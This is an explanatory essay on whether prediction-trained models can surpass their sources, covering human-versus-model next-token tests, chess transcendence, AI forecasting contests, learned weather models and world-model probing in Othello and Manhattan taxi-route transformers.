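Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that even small language models were already better than people at predicting the next token, the task the models are trained on. They asked 60 participants to work through random passages of web text, guessing each token and seeing the right answer before guessing the next. The participants made 18,530 guesses in total, with an average accuracy of 29%. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same data, and a model about a thousandth of its size beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and they did no better than the rest.

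Training scores a model on all the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, not just on its guess at the most likely one. In a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the probabilities that people give to the right token. They showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. Participants rated their confidence on an eleven-level scale from 1% to 99%. People again did worse than small models.

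Both comparisons somewhat exaggerate the gap. Tokens are often fragments of words, and people have no practice guessing fragments. Counting only whole words shrank the gap in accuracy considerably. Some participants also found the scoring in the second experiment confusing, and people are generally poor at putting numbers on their confidence.

Even with these reservations, the result is a reason not to equate superhuman prediction with superhuman intelligence. GPT-2 small often wrote incoherent text that no competent adult would write. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor must weigh all the plausible ones and can use any clue in the text. For example, a model can improve its predictions a lot by knowing how often rare surnames occur. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* adds that the models may predict better than people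 because they store more general knowledge, and that they could still be poor at planning.

### Chess models that outplay the players they learned from

Testing the ceiling requires a task with a clear measure of skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used human chess games from the website Lichess to train three small language models to predict the next character in the written record of a game. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and another up to 1,500. The models never received the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three weak levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

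The models trained on games by players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500, so they played better than anyone in their training data. This happened only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how a program uses the model's probabilities. At temperature 1, the program picks each move with the probability the model gives it. At lower temperatures it increasingly favours the most likely move, and near zero it almost always plays that move.

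Low temperature helps because it works like a majority vote. Suppose three players face the same position, and each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes their usual mistake.

| Move | Player A | Player B | Player C | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| A's mistake | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| B's mistake | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| C's mistake | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% |

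At temperature 1, a program using these predictions plays the best move 40% of the time, as often as each player does. Near temperature zero, it plays the best move every time, although each player usually gets the position wrong. But if all three players favoured the same mistake, the model would give it a probability of 60%, and the program would always play it at this temperature.

Zhang and colleagues proved that low temperature is necessary in an idealised version of this setting, where all players face the same positions and contribute equally to the data. In that version, a program at temperature 1 simulates the players faithfully and gets the average of their results, so it cannot beat the best of them. The improvement came from running the predictor at low temperature, which made it play differently from the players.

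Lowering the temperature from 1 to near zero raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move, on average, for the model trained on the weakest players' games. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, presumably those where a weak player is liable to blunder.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers' explanation is that a player rated 1,000 plays like a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1,500 player differs from a 2,000 player in more than random mistakes. Players rated 1,500 share more of their errors, and a majority vote does not remove errors that most players make. In common positions, moves varied less in the higher-rated games. The researchers warned against reading their result as evidence of superintelligence, because it shows the model removing errors but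 not finding new solutions that a human expert could not have found.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outperform its sources. They invented many facts about fictional people and places, wrote texts in the name of simulated experts who each knew some of the facts, and trained language models on the texts. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent errors, the same voting effect let the model answer more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature.

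Voting fails when most people hold the same false belief, but a model can still do well if people write mainly about what they know. If lawyers write most of the text about contracts, the most likely continuation of a sentence about contracts is what a lawyer would write. Abreu and colleagues gave each expert correct knowledge of 1% or 10% of the facts. The model became nearly perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly within their own fields.

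In the hardest test, the model had to combine facts from different experts' fields to answer questions that no single expert could. For example, one expert might know where a woman was born and another might know who governs that town, and the model had to name who governs her birthplace. It was first given 80,000 worked combinations, each from within one expert's field. It got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate step, the name of the town.

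These experiments show that a model trained on human text is not limited to the level of any one author. However, a superintelligence would have to be far above the best humans in nearly all domains, and choosing the right expert for each question only lets a model match the best expert in each domain. Voting removes random errors but not shared ones. Combining facts produces answers that nobody had, but it was also the hardest task for the models. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme leaves out "skill discovery", which means acquiring an ability that none of the sources had. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would probably require skill discovery.

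### What later training changes

Instruction tuning mainly changes which simulacrum appears. A base model may continue a question with a second question, because questions often come in lists. After tuning, the model gives most of its probability to the words of a helpful assistant. The user no longer has to construct a prompt that makes an answer likely, so the base model's existing abilities become much easier to use.

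Reinforcement learning can go further because it doesn't need a human to have written the answer. Suppose a developer asks a model to factor 8051 and draws 100 attempts. One of them ends with 83 × 97, a short program confirms the product, and the training makes the steps in that attempt more likely. In theory, the effect has a simple form if the developer also penalizes the model for moving away from its original probabilities:

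new probability of an output ∝ original probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong answer earns nothing, and the model starts with a 1% chance of being correct. That chance rises to only 2.7% with β = 1, but to 99.6% with β = 0.1. The model's original predictions still matter, since an answer that never appears among its attempts can't earn a reward. But a model that has learned to solve easy problems reliably will sometimes solve slightly harder ones, and developers can then repeat the process on those.

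The argument for a ceiling and the argument against goals both weaken here. A checker can confirm a proof whether or not a human could have found it, so human text no longer sets the standard. And because training now reinforces outputs based on their results, one can no longer claim that it gives the model no reason to pursue results. One can still describe the model as simulating an assistant, but training has shaped that assistant to succeed at its tasks.

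A developer can also reward a model for accurate predictions rather than for success in the world. Some companies now do this to improve forecasts of political and economic events.

### The record of 2026

Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes in the newsletter article *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) that this removed one of their main reasons for doubting that language models could reason near the frontier of human knowledge. But these results are weak evidence about base models, because developers put their leading models through instruction tuning and a great deal of reinforcement learning. Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can often check the answer.

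Forecasting tests more directly whether a system can be superhuman at prediction on many subjects. In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI systems and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, meaning the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

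On 5 September, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of entrants estimated the chances of events such as new limits on data centres or the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems also came second and fifth, and humans came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, made the winning bot and spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. That is far too little to train a leading language model from scratch, so he almost certainly built on existing ones.

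The win is impressive but does not show that AI is far better at forecasting than the best humans. Hindustan Times points out that the Cup doesn't necessarily attract the world's best forecasters and covers only about four months. The scoring rewarded those who stayed closest to the right answer for longest, which probably helps a machine that can revise every forecast as soon as news arrives. Telling the Future calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

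AI forecasters do much more than predict the next word of a text. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the typical one as a leading commercial model inside a scaffold that guides it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice on when to start additional agents. When the blog's author asked one system whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it started three additional agents and read 16 websites within two minutes, then gave a probability of 7% after five minutes.

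The scaffold seems to matter, though the evidence is rough. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the Cup results of general-purpose models that had only a news search service to help them. One of these, a version of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring 2026 Cup, but only 33rd of the 54 who had answered most of the questions. Preseen's specialised system came third in the same Cup. The two systems may also have used different models, so the difference in rank can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

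Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the British startup Mantic built a forecaster. Mantic trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event happen by this date?". The answers were already known, but they dated from after the period covered by the model's training data. For each question, research agents collected background information, which Mantic stored. The model then reasoned from this information to a probability, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't).

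Like the logarithmic penalty, this reward is highest on average when the forecast matches the true probability. If an event has a true chance of 30%, a forecast of 30% has an expected squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50% and 0.30 for a forecast of 0%. On a scale where answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the training raised the model's score on new questions from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models that Mantic tested. This gain is equivalent to raising the typical probability that the model gave to the actual outcome from about 65% to 69%. Without the stored research and Mantic's forecasting tools, the same training added only three points.

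Mantic's model was trained by reinforcement learning, but it was rewarded for accuracy. The events had already happened and the evidence was fixed, so no forecast could earn a higher reward by changing the outcome. In this respect, the training is more like next-word prediction than like training an agent to win at chess. The complete system is more like an agent, because its research agents choose what to look up to answer the question. They have far more options than a program that decides where to sample a curve, but their task is still to find information.

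Forecasts may begin to affect the events they predict. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Mantic's cofounder says customers already use the company's forecasts when they trade. If a forecast that a share price will fall leads investors to sell, the forecast helps cause the fall. A company that later trained its model on those outcomes would reward the model for the influence of its forecasts as well as their accuracy, even if nobody intended to.

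Most questions in these contests are about what will happen, while governments and companies usually want to know what will happen if they do something, such as how a cut in police funding would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions of this kind than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before the article. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best human forecasters on conditional questions.

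## Weather models that forecast without goals

Machine-learned weather models learn from decades of atmospheric records, not from human writing as language models do, so human authors don't limit what they can predict. A program runs them forward from today's conditions, which makes them simulators in the same sense as a language model that writes a story word by word. Nothing in their training favours one kind of weather over another.

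### From one state of the atmosphere to the next

Conventional forecasts come from programs that solve the equations of fluid motion and heat on a supercomputer. A learned model replaces those equations with a neural network. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones. Its input is two snapshots of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each snapshot contains roughly 87 million numbers, because it gives 84 quantities, such as the temperature, wind and humidity at 13 levels, for every point on a grid with a spacing of about 28 kilometres.

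The network outputs a possible snapshot for six hours later. The program feeds this back in with the newer of the two previous input snapshots, and 60 such steps produce a 15-day forecast. The probability of the whole forecast is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as with the words of a text, except that each step depends only on the two snapshots before it.

Nobody writes physical equations into learned weather models, but such equations helped produce their training data. Most of the models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by fitting a physics-based model to observations. Learned models also usually start their forecasts from a physics-based estimate of current conditions, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025).

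Training compares the network's output with the snapshot that followed. Early models used the squared error, and networks trained this way tend to blur storms. Suppose a town has an even chance of winds of 20 or 60 km/h tomorrow, depending on which side of it a storm passes. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40 km/h, which will not happen in either case.

WeatherNext Cyclones instead produces an ensemble, a set of different forecasts, by making random changes to the network's parameters. Its training uses the continuous ranked probability score, for which lower is better:

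score = average |forecast − outcome| − ½ × average |forecast − another forecast|

If every forecast in the ensemble is 40, the score for the town is 20. If half are 20 and half are 60, the first term is still 20 but the second subtracts 10, so the score is 10. Training therefore rewards an ensemble that contains both outcomes in the right proportions.

As in next-word training, the outcomes are already fixed, so no forecast can earn a better score by changing the weather. But engineers also train these models on runs of several days, in which early outputs become later inputs, so an early output can affect the score through later ones. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this may teach some models to smooth away small features that they can't predict. Here training does favour an output for its effects, but only those on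 the rest of the forecast.

### Forecasts against the physics-based models

*GraphCast* (2022) introduced a DeepMind model that produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate physics-based single forecasts on 90% of 1,380 measures. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, produces ensembles of forecasts instead of single ones. ECMWF has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system since February 2025.

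WeatherNext Cyclones scored better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.2% of the combinations of variable, level and forecast length that Alet and colleagues tested. Its five-day forecasts of a tropical cyclone's position were off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 335 for GenCast and 370 for ECMWF's ensemble. It also forecast wind strength better than a specialised American hurricane model that works on a far finer grid.

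DeepMind employees wrote much of that paper, but outside researchers have reached similar conclusions about storm tracks. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared several learned models with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score, FGN, a closely related DeepMind model, gave a higher probability than the ensemble did to the places where the storm went. But the strongest winds it forecast were too weak. ERA5, on which FGN first trained, also understates the peak winds of cyclones. A learned model can reproduce errors in its training data, just as a language model can repeat mistakes in the text it learned from. WeatherNext Cyclones reduced this problem by also training on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones.

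The physics-based models are still useful. When a storm dropped up to 446 millimetres of rain on the southern Alps in a day, ECMWF found that its physics-based model and its AI model, AIFS, both predicted too little, and that AIFS seemed to miss by more, probably because of its coarser grid. The US National Hurricane Center averages several models in its guidance. According to Alet and colleagues, adding WeatherNext Cyclones improved the average's forecasts of storm tracks by 28%, but its forecasts of wind strength by only 6%. At longer range, WeatherNext Cyclones alone was worse at forecasting wind strength than the average without it.

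In October 2026, early physics-based forecasts predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted from the start that it would go to the western Florida Panhandle. One storm proves little, but the model had also been the most accurate over the whole 2025 Atlantic season, according to an analysis reported in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025). The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy told KJZZ in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that relying on the model makes forecasters uncomfortable because they don't know why it is right. It may have learned how the atmosphere works, or only which weather patterns tend to follow others.

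### Disturbing the starting state

One way to find out is to give a model a situation that its records don't contain. Hakim and Masanam (2023) did this with Huawei's Pangu-Weather model in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*. Nothing in the model's training limits how fast a disturbance can travel, so Hakim and Masanam expected a change in one place to alter the forecast for the whole globe at once.

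They first had to make the weather stand still. They took the average state for a season, x̄, ran the network on it for one step, and subtracted the resulting drift from every later step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

Here N is the network and f is any extra change the researchers make at each step. If the run starts at x̄ and f is zero, the state stays at x̄, so anything that develops in a run must come from the disturbance.

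In one test, researchers added an area of low pressure about five kilometres above the North Pacific and left the wind and temperature unchanged. Outside the tropics, wind normally circles such a low, so the records contain hardly any lows without circling wind. After one hour, air in the model was flowing toward the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the flow had reached 10 metres per second and its direction had shifted clockwise. After six hours, it ran nearly parallel to the lines of equal pressure. The Earth's rotation turns moving air in this direction and at about this rate.

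In another test, they placed lows of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. Those less than about 5 hectopascals (hPa) below the surrounding pressure did not intensify, but stronger ones quickly grew into hurricanes. When they removed all water vapour from the air, a low that had grown into a hurricane died away. Real hurricanes get their energy from condensing vapour.

These experiments are interventions, since the researchers set the variables themselves. In weather records, low pressure and circling wind occur together, so a model could forecast well by relying on either. Changing only the pressure shows how the model's forecast depends on it, much as assigning a treatment at random separates its effect from that of the illness's severity.

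Pangu-Weather probably passed because a snapshot contains most of what determines the next few hours of weather. The snapshot is like a hospital file that includes the severity of each case. It leaves out little that could act as a confounder, so what usually follows an observed state should also follow when someone creates that state on purpose.

This is a partial test of causal knowledge because it covers only causes that appear in the snapshot. Sea temperature is not one of Pangu-Weather's inputs, so the network has to infer a warm ocean from the air above it. Nobody can use it to predict what would happen if the ocean warmed but the air at first stayed the same.

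Hakim and Masanam compared their results with theory and earlier studies, but did not run the same tests on a physics-based model. Later experiments support them in part, but also show that learning to forecast doesn't automatically produce good physical behaviour. In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026), ECMWF researchers started a version of AIFS from ocean waves far outside its training data, and the waves still spread realistically. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) compared four models more strictly. Partway through a 60-day forecast, the researchers replaced one variable, such as temperature, with its true values and checked whether the other variables improved as well. Two general-purpose models spread the correction sensibly, even in the tropics, but the study concludes that others need more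 work.

### Storms missing from the records

A model may respond correctly to a small disturbance and still fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025) by training the model FourCastNet on five versions of the weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained 25 models, five on each version, with different random starting parameters. One version left out every sample with a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics, which removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above.

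They then used the models to forecast 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. Each cyclone's central pressure fell below 970 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly accurate, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the samples, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
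| Strong cyclones in one ocean (western Pacific or North Atlantic) | Pressure fell well below 970 hPa for many storms in that ocean |

When a forecast started from a cyclone stronger than any in their training data, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. Their training data did contain equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but different processes drive those storms. The models had not learned a rule for how cyclones intensify that holds at every strength. The usual scores would not have revealed this failure, because these models forecast ordinary weather and the paths of cyclones about as well as the others did.

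The result for a single ocean is more encouraging. A model could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in the Pacific to those in the Atlantic, even though its input implicitly shows where a storm is. Something similar seems to explain GraphCast's forecast of record rainfall in Dubai in April 2024. Around the city, 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours. Five days ahead, GraphCast had forecast more than 50, although the highest figure for the area in its training data was 33.

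In a 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues distinguish two explanations. GraphCast might have extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or it might have learned from equally heavy rain in similar storms elsewhere, which they call translocation. To test these, they trained GraphCast further on altered records in which no similar storm outside the Dubai area brought more than 30 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 millimetres, although it still predicted the winds and pressure patterns correctly.

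This is good evidence that GraphCast uses what it learns in one region to forecast another. It is weaker evidence that GraphCast cannot extrapolate, because the altered records gave false amounts for heavy rain instead of leaving it out. They taught the network that storms of this kind never bring more than 30 millimetres of rain, and a network able to extrapolate might have lost the ability as a result. The 2025 experiment avoids this problem because it removed strong cyclones without adding false ones.

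Newer models may do better on some extremes. *Beyond the record* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested models that give a single forecast. It adds that checking such forecasts only on extreme days makes even a perfect forecast of the average look too moderate. Suppose tomorrow's high has an even chance of being 38 or 42 °C. The correct forecast of the average is 40, but someone who checks it only when the temperature reached 42 will find it two degrees too low.

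*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) reports that learned ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on probabilistic scores for record-breaking heat. The study leaves open whether the same holds for cyclones and extreme rain. A record hot day may be only slightly hotter than the previous record, but a model trained on nothing above Category 2 has to extrapolate much further to forecast a Category 5 cyclone.

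### A change in the rules

Changing the laws that govern the weather is a harder test than changing the starting state, because the correct forecast from the same starting state is then different. In a physics-based program, a researcher can change the speed of the Earth's rotation by editing a number. In Pangu-Weather, the effects of rotation are spread across the network's parameters. The speed hardly varied over the years covered by the training data, so the data don't show what a different speed would do.

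Hakim and Masanam came closest to such a test when they warmed the air over part of the tropics by 0.1 °C a day. The winds near the heating changed as theory predicts, and over 20 days waves spread from there into higher latitudes. But they added the heat themselves after each step, so the network never had to infer a changed law.

A warmer climate is a more practical case. *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate* (2024) reports that three learned models maintained their forecast scores when started from the warmer conditions of simulated future climates, but their temperatures over land drifted down toward those of the training data. The bias already affects forecasts of today's climate, and *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that adding carbon dioxide as an input does not fully remove it. Carbon dioxide's effect is hard to isolate because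 it rose fairly steadily over the training period, along with much else.

Such a drift matters little in a forecast of a few days, but over decades it can spoil the result. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of learned climate models, researchers raised the sea surface temperature by 2 and 4 °C. The models' results differed much more than they had under the sea temperatures of the training and test periods. Some models did not show the extra warming over land that climate scientists expect. The models had learned a great deal about how weather develops in the climate they were trained on, but they did not reliably predict what happens when the climate changes.

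### Superhuman at one subject

Weather forecasting shows that a system without goals can become better than all earlier methods at a hard and valuable kind of prediction. Physics-based programs had no goals either, but training on records can now produce this skill without anyone writing in the equations. Weather is also unusually safe to predict, because a hurricane, unlike a share price, takes the same path however people respond to the forecast.

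People can still use such a model to pursue a goal. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona that would make it turn toward the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found changes that produced a storm with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. The researchers, who wanted examples for emergency planning, chose the target, and the weather model only calculated what would follow from each starting state.

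None of this makes a weather model superintelligent. WeatherNext Cyclones can't explain a forecast, read a medical paper or determine whether a town has enough buses for an evacuation, so it fails any definition that requires superiority in nearly all cognitive domains. But it is narrow because of its training data, not because it lacks goals. Giving it the goal of protecting people from hurricanes would not supply the missing data about buses.

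## Othello moves, city streets and planetary orbits

Nobody can write down every process behind the weather, so it is hard to tell how much a weather model has learned about them. Board games, street maps and simulated planets are easier to study because researchers know all the rules. They can train a network on sequences that follow the rules, then check whether it has learned the rules themselves or only patterns that usually occur with them.

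A world model is internal information that can be used to predict how an environment behaves. It can include a representation of the current state, such as which discs lie on which squares of a board, and a transition model, which gives the state that follows a particular action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) treats the transition model as the core of a world model. A photograph of a chess game lacks this part, because it shows where every piece is but not how the pieces move.

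### Reading a board from a list of moves

In the game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The list of moves therefore determines the state of the board, but working out that state takes some care because a disc can change colour many times.

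In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to continue such lists. Each square was a separate token, and the network was not given the board, the rules or any indication of which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 championship games. In new games, the first version's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93% for a network with random parameters.

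The network had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues excluded one of Othello's four possible opening moves from the 20 million games they used to train another network, and that network's error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

The researchers used probes to look for a board inside the network. As a network processes a list of moves, each layer computes several hundred numbers, called activations. A probe is a small, separately trained classifier that reads something from these numbers, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. A linear probe, which only adds up the activations with fixed weights, was wrong about 20% of the time at best, while a probe with an extra layer of its own was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

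The better probe is weaker evidence than it seems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe that can do calculations may work out the board itself from whatever record of the moves the activations contain. Li and colleagues' results partly answer this objection. The same kind of probe was wrong about 25% of the time on a network with random parameters, so it evidently needed something that training had produced.

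Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) removed most of the remaining doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that a linear probe could read the board after all if it distinguished the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's, instead of black from white. Suppose one activation is +1 when the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent. A black disc then gives +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. A linear probe for "mine" can use this number directly, but a probe for "black" would have to reverse its weight every turn, and its weight is fixed. A linear probe is too simple to work out the board from the list of moves, so the network must already have done so.

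### Changing the board inside the network

A network could contain a readable board that has no effect on its predictions. Reading the activations is observation in Pearl's sense, and shows only that the activations vary with the board. To find out whether the predictions depend on the internal board, researchers have to change that board while keeping the list of moves the same.

Li and colleagues did this by choosing a square and adjusting the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed. They repeated the adjustment in several successive layers, because the later layers otherwise tended to restore the original board. Then they compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. If there were nine legal moves, for example, they took the nine most probable predictions and counted the legal moves that were missing and the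 illegal ones in their place.

Across 1,000 edits that produced boards from possible games, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Across another 1,000 edits that produced boards no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The impossible boards are the better test because they can't have appeared in the network's training data. They resemble the low-pressure area without circling wind that researchers gave to a weather model.

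With the linear coding, the edit is a single addition:

new activations = old activations + γ × (the probe's weights for the new contents)

Here γ sets the strength of the edit. *MetaOthello* (2026) applied this method to networks trained on more than one variant of Othello, and a probe for the ordinary game could edit boards in another variant about as well. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports similar results for chess.

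The editing experiments show that the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves, but not how it gets from one board to the next. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes Othello as a rule for updating the board together with a constraint on legal moves, and the edits test only the constraint. To test the updating rule, researchers could edit a disc, feed in another move, and check whether the internal board then changes as the rules require.

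There is some indirect evidence about updating. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), Nanda and colleagues could also read from the activations which discs a move flips. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes earlier work that traced part of the update to a single unit, which becomes active after a trapping move and changes the colour of the trapped discs on the internal board.

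Cao and colleagues trained linear probes that separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no opposing discs, and playing out of turn. They leave open whether the network uses this information. They also found that the network gives illegal moves a combined probability of about 7% near the end of a game, though its most probable move is almost always legal.

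### Two routes to the same corner

Counting a model's legal moves can be a very weak test of whether it represents the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that has no information about the board and always gives every column the same probability will name a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

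Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan. Public records gave the start and end of real rides, and the researchers generated the turns on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way stretches of street. They trained transformers on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths on maps with distances randomly altered to imitate traffic, and random walks. Each sequence began with the start and the destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "southwest".

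All three networks did well by the usual measures. Their most probable next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe correctly identified the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. 97% of the first network's routes between new pairs of start and destination were the shortest possible.

The researchers then applied two stricter tests. In the compression test, two different routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so every legal continuation of one is a legal continuation of the other. They generated 30 continuations of the first route, and the network passed on that pair only if it also gave every turn in them a probability of at least 1% after the second route.

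The distinction test compares two routes that lead to different situations, so that some continuations are legal after only one of them. For example, "north, then east" may be legal from one corner but lead into a wall from the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network also treats as legal after only the correct route. Precision is the share of continuations the network treats as legal after only one route that really are so on the map. The researchers ran the same tests on the two Othello networks of Li and colleagues, with board positions in place of intersections.

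| Training data | Sequences | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with altered distances | 31 million | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | about 110,000 | 0% | 65% | 27% |
| Othello, random legal games | 20 million | 98% | 99% | 100% |

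Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added a new street only when a route included a turn that doesn't exist. The random-walk network's map was a tangle, with some streets that left an intersection northwest but ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, they added random mistakes to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, and the map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

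In a last experiment, they forced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. When each turn had a 1% chance of replacement, only 66% of the routes from the shortest-path network remained valid, and at 10% only 6% did. An average route in its training data had about 38 turns, so at the 1% rate about two thirds of the routes should have had no detour, and hardly any of the routes with a detour can have remained valid. The random-walk network was much more robust, with 93% of its routes still valid when half the turns were replaced and 51% when three quarters were.

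The Othello networks differed even more. When 10% of moves were replaced with random legal ones, the network trained on random games still completed 97% of games legally, while the one trained on championship games completed 5%. This is good evidence that the first network has learned how the board changes after any legal move, including bad ones.

The low compression scores are harder to interpret. The test counts any legal continuation as correct, but training rewards a network for predicting what players and drivers do. Two championship games can reach the same board by different openings, and the order of moves may give a clue to who is playing. A perfect predictor of championship games could therefore be right to give different probabilities after the two openings. The test is also strict, because a network fails on a pair if even one of 30 continuations is bad. If each continuation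 had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, the network would fail on about half the pairs, as the random-walk network did. Neither point is a reason to discount the illegal moves after detours.

### An accurate map that the network misuses

Vafa and colleagues concluded that their transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They had judged the map mainly by the routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and came to a different conclusion.

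They found a pattern of activations for each intersection and could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the network uses these patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the pattern for an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn was, at least once, the one that would reach the destination from the substituted intersection.

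They also tested the network's transition model, a kind of test that was missing for Othello. They inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a legal turn, and measured which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. The network therefore has a good transition model, although it is less accurate than the network's representation of the taxi's position.

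Whoever writes the input chooses the destination, and a separate pattern encodes its direction. Clamping the pattern to "north" made the taxi head north. Removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations much harder to reach. Training on random walks produced this pattern because every sequence named its destination in advance. A walk that must end in a certain place tends to drift toward it, so the direction helps to predict the turns.

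Beckmann and colleagues attribute the bad routes to errors in how the network tracks its location. Thousands of intersections share 1,600 activations, so their patterns overlap, and sometimes the signal for the true location becomes so weak that another intersection's pattern dominates. The network may then choose a turn that is allowed at that other intersection but illegal at its true location. Many of these errors don't lead to illegal turns, because intersections with similar patterns tend to allow the same turns.

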